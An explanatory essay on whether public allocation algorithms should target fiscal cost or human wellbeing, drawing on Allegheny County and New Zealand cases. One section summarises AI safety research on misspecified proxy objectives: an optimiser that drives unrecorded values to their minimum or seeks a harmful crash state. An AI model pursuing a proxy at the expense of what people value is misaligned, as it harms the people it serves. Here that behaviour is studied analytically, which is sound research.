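# Choosing an objective for public algorithms: fiscal cost or human wellbeing

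## What a public algorithm is told to optimise

An allocation algorithm is a procedure that helps a public agency decide who comes first for a service with too few places. Agencies use these algorithms for housing, intensive job support, extra health care and help for pupils at risk of leaving school early. Most of the recent ones use a statistical model. Analysts search past records for patterns that preceded some outcome, then use those patterns to score each new applicant. People with the highest scores go to the front of the queue.

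An algorithm's target is the quantity its score estimates. It may be the amount a person will draw in welfare payments, how badly off the person is, or how much the service would improve the person's life. These quantities rank people differently, so choosing a target means choosing whom to help. The main dispute is over whether to measure the target in public money or human wellbeing.

### From eligibility to cut-off

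Since August 2020, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used one of the county's algorithms to order the waiting list for long-term housing for homeless people. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) describes the procedure. Federal criteria determine who may join the list. A model then uses records of criminal justice, behavioural health care, child protection and past homelessness services to estimate the chance of four events over the next twelve months if the person stays unhoused: an inpatient mental health stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and another spell of homelessness. The county combines the four estimates into one score from 1 to 10 and ranks the list by it. When a unit becomes vacant, the person or family with the highest score is next in line, but a coordinator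 makes the referral, and staff can argue for someone whose score does not fit what that person has told them.

Capacity sets the cut-off. In 2019 about 800 units became available, while the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households. In the model in Moon and Guha (2026), *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, the agency serves ranked groups in order until the budget runs out partway through one of them, the "cutoff category", whose members have equal chances of getting the remaining places. Suppose there are 100 places, 80 people with a score of ten and 60 with a score of nine. Everyone with a ten gets a place, each person with a nine has a one-in-three chance, and those with an eight have none. A small change in the scoring can therefore change whether people near the cut-off get a place without affecting most others.

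Some schemes rely less on the score. In July 2026 the county launched a psychiatrist-led team for people who live on the street and whom ordinary treatment has not reached. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026), a model supplies 100 names a month for a team with room for 20 to 30 people. Caseworkers and clinicians review every name, along with others that outreach workers and crisis teams suggest. The 100 names still come from the top of a ranking, so the county still has to choose a target for the model.

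### The choice that comes before the data

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, put the whole problem in one line. Let x stand for what the agency knows about a person, y for the outcome it cares about, and α for the share of people it can serve. A policy π assigns each x a probability of getting the service. A utility function u states the value the planner attaches to serving, or not serving, a person with outcome y. The planner then looks for the policy that solves

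maximise E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α,

where E is the average over the population. A large technical literature concerns how to find the best π. Nobody can start on that until y, u and α are in place, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that y and u between them encode the planner's objective. To reach jobseekers at risk of long unemployment, for instance, a planner can let u equal 1 for each person served whose y passes some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The best rule is then to rank people by their predicted chance of passing it. Replace months out of work with dollars of benefit, and the same mathematics yields a different list that is just as optimal.

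Choosing the utility function takes as much judgement as choosing the outcome. For the street team, the county's analysts predict four events in the coming year: involuntary hospitalisation, a jail booking, contact with the shelter system and a fatal overdose. They rank people by a weighted sum of the four predictions, rather than by the chance that at least one event happens, because they wanted to prioritise people who face several of these dangers at once. Someone almost certain to use a shelter but unlikely to experience the other three events would rank near the top by the chance of at least one event, but lower by the weighted sum. More data could not have settled which ranking to use, because the choice depends on whom the county wants to prioritise.

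*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. It found that the people involved negotiate the problem as they go, rarely with explicit thought about values, and that the available data shape the question as much as the goal does. In its hiring example, an employer wants "good" sales staff but has no measure of good, and so ends up predicting sales figures.

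Governments have the same discretion as companies over what an algorithm optimises, as a change to the Allegheny housing score shows. Until 2025, the score's target left out future homelessness. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), a methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, shows that the old score predicted this outcome barely better than chance. Given one person who became homeless again within the year and one who did not, it ranked the first higher 54% of the time. The analysts added homelessness to the target with half the total weight, leaving a sixth each for jail, emergency room use and psychiatric stays. The new score ranked the first person higher 68% of the time.

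The update also changed who scored highest. Women's share of single applicants with the highest score fell from 30% to 23%, and their share among high-scoring families fell from 83% to 71%, because the men in the data had a higher risk of becoming homeless again. The county concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". That is fair on race, where the shares barely moved, but hard to accept on sex. The two versions differ because the county changed what it wanted to predict, not because either contains an arithmetic error.

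### Four candidate targets

Let C₁ and C₀ be an applicant's future cost to the government with and without the service, and let W₁ and W₀ be the applicant's wellbeing in the same two cases. Most proposed targets amount to one of four quantities.

| Target | Quantity the agency estimates | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Level of future cost | C₀ | People likely to cost the most without the service |
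| Fiscal saving | C₀ − C₁ | People whose cost the service would reduce most |
| Present need | W₀ | People who are worst off now, or soon will be without help |
| Expected gain in wellbeing | W₁ − W₀ | People whose lives the service would improve most |

Two of these are levels and two are treatment effects, meaning the difference a service makes to someone's outcome. A high level doesn't always come with a large effect. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student with a high predicted chance of dropping out who is about to move to another city. The prediction may be right, but extra tutoring would do little. Similarly, a person with a permanent disability may draw large payments for life whatever job support the agency offers, so the level of spending is high but the support saves almost nothing.

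It is much easier to estimate how people will fare without a service than how much the service would help them. As Sharma and Wilder (2024) explain in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, an agency can predict how people fare without a service from records that predate it. To estimate the service's effect, the agency has to compare people who received it with similar people who did not, ideally in a randomised trial, because no one can be observed both with and without the service. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, find that purely predictive targets are more common in practice. They also see a principled case for putting the neediest first, which is one such target, because it matches a widely shared idea of what people deserve, even if another ordering would produce larger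 total gains.

The Allegheny housing score is mostly a measure of need in this sense. Its analysts wanted it to estimate the risk a person faces without a housing unit, so they trained the model only on people who had not received housing and gave extra weight to those who resembled the people who had. But they added homelessness to the target because of the expected benefit of housing. They cite evidence that the housing programmes nearly eliminate the risk of future homelessness, so a unit is most likely to help people at high risk of it.

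### Three ways to measure wellbeing

Unlike cost, W in the table above has no unit, and researchers have three broad ways of supplying one. The first is self-reported life satisfaction, which surveys measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. One point on that scale for one person for one year is a WELLBY, which lets analysts add up gains across people.

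Lists of objective conditions leave feelings out. They record whether a person has, say, a secure home, enough income and reasonable health.

A multidimensional index weights several areas of life, which may include life satisfaction, and combines them into a single score. Someone has to choose the weights, such as how much a better home counts relative to better health.

### Proxies and construct validity

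In every family, the recorded number is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social sciences' approach to proxies into computer science. It starts from constructs, which are abstractions, such as socioeconomic status, that no one can observe directly. Researchers infer a construct from things they can observe, and every such inference involves assumptions. For example, using income to measure socioeconomic status assumes both that status is the same thing as income and that the income figure is right.

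Either assumption can fail. As an example of the second failing, Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. The system added up earnings over a rolling one-month period. A claimant whose employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose money as a result.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist on the word degree, and they split the idea into seven aspects:

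- face validity: the measurements look plausible;
- content validity: they cover the whole construct and nothing else;
- convergent validity: they agree with established measures of the same thing;
- discriminant validity: they do not pick up some other construct by accident;
- predictive validity: they forecast related facts that played no part in the measure;
- hypothesis validity: they support sensible hypotheses about the construct;
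- consequential validity: using them has acceptable effects on the world.

A measure can do well on one aspect of validity and poorly on another. Allegheny County calls the four events in its housing score "indicators of harm", and it checked them against deaths, which the model is not designed to predict. People in the top tenth of risk were about twice as likely as everyone else to die within twelve months. This is decent evidence of predictive validity but weaker evidence of content validity, because all four events are contacts with an institution. They miss people who suffer without going to a jail, a hospital or a shelter. The county acknowledges a similar problem in its street programme. It says a list from the model alone would favour people with "more prominent administrative data", which is one reason outreach workers can add names.

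Ordinary accuracy tests do not catch such failures. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, explains that the usual evaluation compares predictions with the proxy, so an algorithm can pass and still be invalid for its intended purpose. In one of Coston's examples, a British welfare department wanted to find fraud. Fraud requires intent, which records do not show, so the department's algorithm instead predicted which claims contained an inaccuracy, and these include honest mistakes. A model could predict inaccuracies perfectly and still direct investigators to honest people. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than other kinds. The best-known case is an American health algorithm. Chicago Booth reports that it forecast costs equally well for Black and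 white patients but understated how ill the Black patients were.

Coston proposes a partial remedy, in which the evaluator picks an outcome the algorithm should not predict, such as an applicant's race, and tests whether the algorithm predicts the permitted outcomes better than that one. On university admissions data, the test showed that the algorithm predicted the permitted outcomes better than it predicted gender, but did not show the same for race.

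Objective specification, the task of stating in measurable terms what a system should pursue, includes deciding what is worth pursuing as well as finding a valid measure of it. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about how to measure an agreed construct, where evidence can help, from disagreements about what the construct means, which are about values. They think people should debate those values openly and not through the choice of a formula.

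An agency that ranks people by cost in order to reach the neediest is using cost as a proxy for need. Researchers can test whether cost tracks need, and may find that it doesn't. That finding would not be an objection to an agency that openly aims to spend less, so its critics have to argue about what public services are for. But this agency may also be using a proxy without noticing it, if it ranks people by how much they cost rather than by how much it could save on them.

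### Why agencies favour cost

The simplest reason for choosing cost as the objective is that the figures already exist. An agency that pays benefits has a record of every payment to every recipient, and no wellbeing survey comes close to that coverage. Liu and colleagues make the same observation about health care, where billing records hold the costs. They write that the choice follows naturally from the way institutions generate data, most of which they collect to run their own operations, though an outside researcher may think it naive.

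Costs are also easy to combine. An agency can add a dollar of housing assistance to a dollar of disability benefit without debating weights, whereas the Allegheny analysts had to decide that homelessness should count for as much as their other three harms together. But a cost target still weights each event by what it costs the agency. A fatal overdose, one of the harms in the street team's score, ends a person's benefit payments and so lowers the forecast cost.

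A fiscal objective also suits the budget process. Treasuries make plans and compare departments in terms of money, so a ministry that can express its results as lower future spending has a case its finance officials can use directly. New Zealand went further than most countries and had actuaries forecast the lifetime cost of benefits for its welfare clients.

A single figure also looks neutral. Wang and colleagues write that predictive targets of every kind seem "to remove politics from policymaking", but they think this appearance is false because people chose the target. They take seriously the counterargument that a cost target is at least definite enough for an outsider to check. The rules that such algorithms replace often had vague goals, put together from categories that seemed deserving, and officials seldom tested whether the rules achieved anything.

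## Theory: when cost and wellbeing pick different people

### The planner's problem

Suppose an agency has k places on a service and more than k applicants, and that a place costs the same whoever fills it. For each applicant i, let gᵢ be the expected gain in wellbeing (W₁ − W₀) and sᵢ the fiscal saving (C₀ − C₁). The planner also has to supply two numbers that no dataset contains. One is a welfare weight, ωᵢ, which sets how much a gain to this person counts relative to the same gain to someone else. The other is λ, the value of a dollar of savings in units of wellbeing. The planner then looks for the set S of at most k people that maximises

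Σ (ωᵢgᵢ + λsᵢ), summed over everyone in S.

If one person's place does not change what another person gets from theirs, the solution is to serve the k applicants with the highest ωᵢgᵢ + λsᵢ. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) reaches the same rule in a model with a single "welfare improvement" per person. Both versions require predicting a treatment effect.

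Even a planner who cares only about wellbeing has a reason to include the savings term, because the government can spend the money it saves on something else. If the next best use of that money buys one WELLBY for every $20,000, a saving of $12,000 is worth 0.6 WELLBYs. Defenders of fiscal targets are therefore right to insist on counting savings.

An agency that ranks people by forecast cost replaces ωᵢgᵢ + λsᵢ with C₀. This involves three substitutions, and an agency could make any one of them without the others.

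The agency ranks people by the level of their cost, while the planner's problem depends on how much the service changes it. Because the agency ignores C₁, its list would be the same even if the service had no effect on anyone.

Ranking people by forecast cost also substitutes money for wellbeing. If the service relieves someone's pain or loneliness without changing their benefit payments, the relief doesn't affect their rank. People outside the benefit system have no forecast cost, so they rank last, however much they would gain.

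Finally, ranking by forecast cost counts every dollar equally, whoever draws it, instead of taking a view about who should have priority. Legislators have arguably already expressed such a view in the benefit rules, which pay more to people who have disabilities or children, but a lifetime forecast also depends on things that have little to do with need. Of two people in the same trouble, the younger usually has the higher forecast because they have more years left to draw benefits. A plain ranking by WELLBYs gained also uses equal weights, because a one-point gain counts the same for someone at 2 out of 10 as for someone at 8.

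### Four applicants, two places

An invented example shows how far the rankings can diverge.

| Applicant | Forecast cost | Fiscal saving | Wellbeing gain (WELLBYs) | Life satisfaction now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $240,000 | $12,000 | 0.2 | 3 |
| B | $30,000 | $8,000 | 1.0 | 6 |
| C | $310,000 | $2,000 | 1.5 | 5 |
| D | $0 | $0 | 1.2 | 2 |

D draws no benefit, perhaps because a relative supports them. With two places, four simple targets lead to four different pairs.

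| Rank by | Who gets a place | Total saving | Total gain (WELLBYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast cost | C and A | $14,000 | 1.7 |
| Fiscal saving | A and B | $20,000 | 1.2 |
| Wellbeing gain | C and D | $2,000 | 2.7 |
| Lowest satisfaction | D and A | $12,000 | 1.4 |

Choosing people by forecast cost is a poor way even to save money. Serving C and A, whose combined forecast is $550,000, saves $14,000, while serving A and B saves $20,000 even though their combined forecast is only $270,000. C ranks first by both forecast cost and wellbeing gain, but only by coincidence, because C's large benefit payments are not the reason the service helps C so much.

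With equal weights and a WELLBY priced at $20,000, giving A a place is worth 0.8 WELLBYs, B 1.4, C 1.6 and D 1.2, so the planner chooses B and C. None of the four simple rankings produces that pair. The best pair depends on what a WELLBY costs to buy elsewhere. Above $40,000, savings are worth little and the best pair is C and D. Between about $7,700 and $40,000 it is B and C, and below that range it is A and B. With equal weights, no price makes A and C the best pair.

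A planner who chose D and A, the two least satisfied people, could easily justify choosing D, who is the worst off and would gain a lot from the service. Choosing A is harder to justify. Leaving savings aside, the planner would have to count a point of wellbeing for A at more than 7.5 times a point for C. Some people would accept that because A's life is going badly, but the service would do little to improve it.

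The example assumes that the agency knows all these numbers. In practice, it can forecast C₀ from its own records, but estimates of g are noisy, and survey researchers dispute how well a WELLBY measures wellbeing. An agency with very poor estimates of g might do better with a crude proxy. Still, the planner's problem suggests that a cost forecast is better used as one input for predicting who will gain. If high forecast cost does predict that the service will help, a model of gains can include that relationship.

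### When the rankings would still agree

Forecast cost would be a harmless target if a higher forecast always went with a higher value of ωᵢgᵢ + λsᵢ, because both scores would then give the same list. This could happen if the service cut everyone's cost by the same percentage and people's weighted gains rose with the savings. The example doesn't meet the first condition, because the service cuts A's cost by 5%, B's by 27% and C's by less than 1%.

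An agency with k places doesn't need the cost and wellbeing rankings to agree completely, as long as nobody below the cut-off is a better choice than anyone above it. The order within each group doesn't matter.

Job support is probably the best case for a cost target. When someone leaves long-term benefits for a decent job, the job saves the government money and often improves the person's life. The link between savings and wellbeing is weaker when people leave benefits without finding work, or when their costs are high for reasons job support cannot change. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, describes assigning jobseekers to programmes as a trade-off between serving those at highest risk of unemployment and those the programme would help most. On this account, even a perfect forecast of unemployment may not maximise welfare, so caseworkers may be able to improve on it.

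Some decisions require only a forecast. The economists' standard example, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella doesn't affect the rain and is useful whenever it rains, so a weather forecast is enough to decide. Kleinberg and colleagues think many policy problems are like this. Wang and colleagues disagree, and report that they have not found any that are. They examine Kleinberg and colleagues' main case, denying hip and knee replacements to patients who will probably die within a year of surgery. Replacing the riskiest tenth with healthier patients would avert 10,512 futile operations, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, almost four for each futile operation averted. The calculation also treats patients with the same risk of death as if they would benefit equally from a new hip.

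### Savings as a cost offset

Economists have a measure that counts fiscal savings without making them the goal. It is the marginal value of public funds, or MVPF, which Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, calculated for 133 policy changes in the United States:

MVPF = recipients' willingness to pay ÷ (upfront spending − long-run savings to government).

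The marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is recipients' willingness to pay for a policy divided by its net cost to the government. Willingness to pay is the most that recipients would give up, in dollars, to have the policy. A plain transfer of $1 that changes nobody's behaviour has an MVPF of 1. If a policy leads people to earn more and pay more tax, its net cost falls and its MVPF rises. If the government recovers its whole outlay, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser define the MVPF as infinite, because recipients gain at no net cost to the government. They found that four large expansions of children's health insurance returned an average of $1.78 to the government for every $1 spent. For most policies aimed at adults, the MVPF was between 0.5 and 2.

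Savings can matter a lot in this framework, but only because they make it cheaper to give people something they value. If recipients place no value on a policy, its numerator is zero, however much money it saves.

American welfare reform shows why that matters. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers ran 27 large randomised trials of state reforms with more than 100,000 families. The reforms had low net costs, but many combined job-search help with benefit cuts for people who broke the programme's rules. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser could not tell whether the families would have paid to take part or to stay out, so they gave no reliable MVPF for any of the reforms. An official whose only objective was fiscal saving could still have called the reforms a success.

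The MVPF does not settle who deserves priority. Suppose policy A has an MVPF of 2 and policy B an MVPF of 1. Moving money from B to A is an improvement only if one would rather give $2 to A's recipients than $1 to B's. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser find fairly low MVPFs for payments to disabled children and their families, but say this does not make the payments undesirable. Poor people cannot pay much for anything, however badly they need it, and welfare weights have to correct for this too.

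Economists designed the measure to compare policies, and it needs some care when an agency uses it to choose between people. Suppose each place in the four-person example costs $15,000 and everyone would pay $20,000 for a WELLBY.

| Applicant | Willingness to pay | Net cost | MVPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | $3,000 | 1.3 |
| B | $20,000 | $7,000 | 2.9 |
| C | $30,000 | $13,000 | 2.3 |
| D | $24,000 | $15,000 | 1.6 |

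A, who saves the government the most, now comes last. B and C are the top two, as in the planner's problem. But if there were only one place, it would go to B under the MVPF and to C under the planner's sum, which is 1.6 WELLBYs for C and 1.4 for B.

This is a small version of a dispute among economists about how to rank policies. García and Heckman want to rank them by benefits minus costs. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser reply in *The Case for Using the MVPF in Empirical Welfare Analysis* (2022) that a government can repeat a cheap policy. In their example, one policy brings $500 of benefits at a net cost of $75, and another brings $100 of benefits at a net cost of $1. The government could carry out the second policy 75 times for the price of the first and produce $7,500 of benefits.

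That is a good reply when money is the only limit, but an agency with one place left cannot serve B 75 times. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser object that the case for differences relies on a fixed amount of upfront spending, but a fixed number of equally expensive places also fixes upfront spending. The difference therefore seems the better guide for choosing whom to serve. The ratio is more useful earlier, when a treasury decides how many places to fund.

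### Objectives that leave things out

In the four-person example, a poor target leads the agency to choose the wrong two people. AI safety research contains a much more alarming result about incomplete objectives. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only J of these attributes, where J < L, and the machine keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

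Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled.

A minimum may be tolerable, so the main theorem adds two conditions under which it is intolerable. The first, called compactness, means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, the machine eventually pushes the person's overall utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the machine optimises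 it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content, whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. They optimised every pair of these attributes, and each time the designer ended up worse off than at the start.

The harm from omitting attributes from an objective depends heavily on how far those attributes can fall. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, considers a world with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Total value is x + y, neither good can go below zero, and resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, total value has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, total value has risen from 4 to 4.25, even though all the beauty has gone. Neth therefore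 suggests a different condition for real harm: the world today has some of an omitted good, and any world with the minimum of that good would be worse than today's. This seems to fit many things that people value and agencies do not record.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a proxy can be dangerous even when it omits no attribute. In their example, a machine controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. The machine values three of these states as its designers do, but it values the fourth, a crash, above the rest. A powerful enough optimiser will find that state. The result holds as optimising power grows without limit, and Cross and colleagues take it as a reason to build systems that optimise less hard.

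An allocation algorithm has very little of that power. It ranks applicants, and staff serve the first k. It cannot drain resources from the rest of the world to raise its score. If the service harms nobody, every possible list leaves the applicants at least as well off as if the agency had served no one. In the four-person example, with equal weights and a WELLBY at $20,000, the worst pair is worth 2.0 WELLBYs, the best pair 3.0, and the pair chosen by forecast cost 2.4. Neth calls the shortfall from the best possible result, here 0.6, the "ideal proxy loss". The "actual proxy loss", the fall from the starting point, is negative because people have gained. So the theorem does not show that a cost-based queue makes people worse off than having no service, though the queue can still leave them worse off than the rule it replaced. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020)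 lists the theorem's applicability to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns.

The theorem becomes more relevant when the target is used for more than ordering a queue. Suppose a ministry tells its managers to reduce forecast cost across the whole caseload, year after year. They can tighten eligibility, redesign services, and penalise people who miss appointments. They have many more ways to lower forecast cost while harming things it leaves out, and many more chances to do so. Some of those things can get much worse, since even an early death, from obesity for instance, lowers a person's forecast cost.

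Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The machine could keep the missing attributes constant while it improves the others, or people could revise the objective at regular intervals. Neth points out that both require someone to measure the missing attributes, and that the proxy was used because they are hard to measure. Neth more modestly suggests pursuing the proxy, monitoring whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stopping if they are getting worse. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy. A welfare agency would survey the people it serves, even if their answers never affect anyone's rank. The survey could show that lives are getting worse on average even if it were too imprecise to rank individuals.

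### The case against ranking people by predictions

Wang and colleagues think that a better target would leave most of the problems unsolved. They use the term predictive optimisation for any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. In their 2023 draft, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they write that these systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

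Two of the seven objections are about the target: a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and the recorded quantity may not be the one that matters. Moving from forecast cost to expected wellbeing gain is an attempt to answer both, but it does not address the other five. The training data may come from a different population, people's lives are hard to predict, and error rates differ between groups. Applicants cannot easily challenge a score they do not understand, and people may change their behaviour once they know what raises their score.

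A proposal for American kidney transplants shows that targets based on benefit have these problems too. The Life Years from Transplant score would have given priority to patients who stood to gain the most years of life, which is close to what the planner's problem recommends. But it ranked pairs of patients in the wrong order 32% of the time. It would also have rewarded neglect, since patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. Both problems contributed to its rejection. Life satisfaction is probably even easier to manipulate, because people have a reason to give a low answer if it moves them up the queue. A cost target has an advantage here, since nobody can change a record of past benefit payments by answering a survey differently.

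Wang and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof, but they do not ask for a ban. They set a higher bar when the stakes are severe, people have no alternative provider, or the decision imposes a burden. Several of their eight cases impose burdens, such as detention before trial or an investigation for child abuse. An offer of job support is not a burden of this kind, though being passed over for it can still do lasting harm.

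One alternative they recommend is to rank broad categories of people. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American states prioritized groups, such as older people, health workers and other essential workers, rather than ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. States used age as a proxy for risk, but they also put health workers early because people felt those workers had earned it. Anyone could understand the order, argue about it and work out roughly when their own turn would come.

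Moon and Guha instead object to strict ranking itself, whatever the target. They compare it with a weighted scheme in which each category gets a fixed share of the places. Using shelter data from a large North American city, they modelled a rule that houses families before single adults. Refugees were more likely than others to be in families, so with enough housing for 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees would get a home, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. An official might see a gap of about one percentage point, while a single adult who is not a refugee might notice that refugees have a 26% better chance. Giving families 70% of the places and single adults 30% cuts that relative advantage to 13%.

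The relative gap can be very large when places are scarce. If 40% of one group get help and 1% of another, the first group's chances are 40 times as good. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the ratio falls to about 20, although the gap is still 39 points. The ratio is this sensitive partly because its denominator is tiny, and it is not obvious that officials should base decisions on it. Fixed shares also have a drawback, because they give places to people whom the agency considers lower priority. Moon and Guha say they do not want to delegitimise prioritisation, and they accept that lotteries and first-come-first-served queues may be ethically unacceptable when some people need help far more than others.

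The main reply to all these critics is that an agency with too few places will have to choose people somehow. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, argue that the fair comparison is between an algorithm and whatever the agency would do without it. In American social policy, that usually means categories that officials choose by hand. They think researchers have paid too little attention to the costs of those categories, such as well-organised groups lobbying for a category of their own, and to the chance that predictive algorithms could narrow inequalities. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that a predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

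The reply is sound, but it justifies ranking in general rather than any particular target. It also applies to the critics' own alternatives. Whoever decided that vaccines should go to older people first had a target in mind, even if they never wrote it as a formula.

Another of Wang and colleagues' alternatives, the partial lottery, comes closest to avoiding the problem. The agency sets a minimum standard and draws names at random from everyone who meets it. This resembles the quantilizer, a design Cross and colleagues favour for AI systems, which selects from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the best one. Someone still has to define the standard, but a lottery is a useful benchmark, and ranking by a bad target can do worse. Drawing two of the four applicants at random would, on average, produce 1.95 WELLBYs and save $11,000. Ranking by forecast cost produces 1.7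 WELLBYs and saves $14,000. At $20,000 per WELLBY, the lottery is slightly better. The numbers are invented, so they show only that this can happen. Finding out how often requires experiments that measure treatment effects.

The agency could also try to fund more places. Perdomo compares the benefit of slightly wider access with the benefit of slightly better prediction. In the simplest version of the model, the first is γ/α times the second, where α is the share of people the agency can serve and γ² is the share of the variation in benefits that its predictions explain. If the predictions explain 4% of the variation and the agency can serve 2% of people, slightly wider access brings 0.2/0.02, or 10, times the benefit of slightly better prediction. The agency should then spend the money on places unless wider access costs ten times as much as better prediction. This result holds only for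 services that help most of the people who might receive them.

But Perdomo's planner already predicts how much each person would benefit. An agency that ranks people by forecast cost could also change what it predicts. In the four-person example, giving A's place to B loses $4,000 in savings and adds 0.8 WELLBYs without any new places, although the agency would first have to find out who gains.

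## A deployed system: New Zealand's forecast of lifetime benefit cost

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which pays the country's working-age benefits, has tried to predict who gains from its services. It had too little data to do this for its most intensive service, so it ranked people for that service by their forecast lifetime benefit cost. The forecast came from the government's decision in the early 2010s to value the welfare system much as an insurer values its claims. All sums below are in New Zealand dollars.

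### An idea from accident insurance

New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, covers residents and visitors for injuries, whoever was at fault. Some injured people draw weekly payments for decades, so outside actuaries estimate each year how much the corporation will have to pay on accidents that have already happened. In June 2010 the estimate was $27 billion, according to *Actuarial advice of feasibility* (Greenfield, 2011), which the ministry and the Treasury commissioned from the actuarial firm Taylor Fry.

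Cabinet set up a Welfare Working Group in April 2010 and asked it, among other things, what welfare could learn from insurers. In its February 2011 report, the group found that the benefit system gave weak signals about the value of helping people early. It recommended targets for reducing future liability, meaning the cost of benefits still to come. Suppose a course costs $5,000 and would lower someone's benefit payments by $2,000 a year for the next ten years. This year's accounts would show only the $5,000, while a lifetime forecast would also show the saving.

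Greenfield concluded that a valuation of welfare was feasible and would be a world first. Ministers would follow the total forecast cost for the whole system. Senior managers would break it down by groups of similar claimants and decide where to put resources. Other staff would devise ways of getting people into work, test them in controlled trials where possible, and feed the measured savings back into the forecast.

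Greenfield wanted employment to be the main aim, with lower cost as its result. If costs fell because people found jobs, the saving on benefits could be a proxy for gains elsewhere, such as higher productivity and tax revenue. A government could also reduce the forecast by making benefits harder to get, but Greenfield expected that to increase homelessness and the cost of health care and justice. The proxy fails in that case, and the total alone does not show which case occurred, because the ministry saves money whether someone starts a job or merely loses a benefit.

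### Who and what to count

An insurer's liability begins with an accident, but a welfare liability has no such clear starting point, so the actuaries had to choose whose future costs to include. They could count everyone from birth, everyone from the age of 18, everyone who had ever received a benefit, or only those currently receiving one. Greenfield saw little point in counting the whole population, because most New Zealanders never receive a benefit. Greenfield left open whether to count former recipients, who are more likely than other people to need help in the future, because leaving them out makes the modelling easier.

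In *The 'Investment Approach' is Not an Investment Approach*, Rosenberg (2015), the economist at the New Zealand Council of Trade Unions, describes the valuations that followed as forecasts for current beneficiaries. Rosenberg reports that the actuaries used two decades of benefit records to project each person's future use of the system.

Greenfield's study included the main benefits for unemployed people, sole parents, and people with an illness or disability, along with supplementary benefits, hardship payments, and the cost of case management and employment programmes. It excluded the state pension, so the forecast stopped at 65 for almost everyone. The ministry and the Treasury also told Greenfield to leave out effects on health care, justice and education. If a service kept someone out of hospital but did not change their benefit payments, the valuation would not record any saving.

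Australia adopted a broader version, the Priority Investment Approach, in 2015. Its actuaries forecast lifetime benefit costs for the whole resident population, including people who had never claimed a benefit, and counted the age pension. The Australian government used the results mainly to identify groups at risk of long periods on benefits, such as young carers and young parents, and funded trials of new services for them. In New Zealand, a cost forecast also helped decide which individuals received a service.

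### How the forecast works

Greenfield recommended adapting a method from accident insurance, "payments per active claim", in which actuaries multiply the number of people still receiving payments by the average payment. For one group of claimants, the calculation is

V = Σ N · qₜ · mₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over future years t.

N is the number of people in the group today, qₜ is the share of them who will receive a benefit in year t, mₜ is the average amount each will cost that year, and r is the discount rate.

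In an invented group of 1,000 people, each person costs $15,000 for every year they receive a benefit. Past records suggest that 70% of them will receive one next year, 50% the year after and 40% in the third year. The payments come to $10.5 million, $7.5 million and $6 million, or $24 million in all. At a discount rate of 4%, they are worth $22.4 million today. A full valuation repeats this calculation for many groups and extends it until everyone reaches 65.

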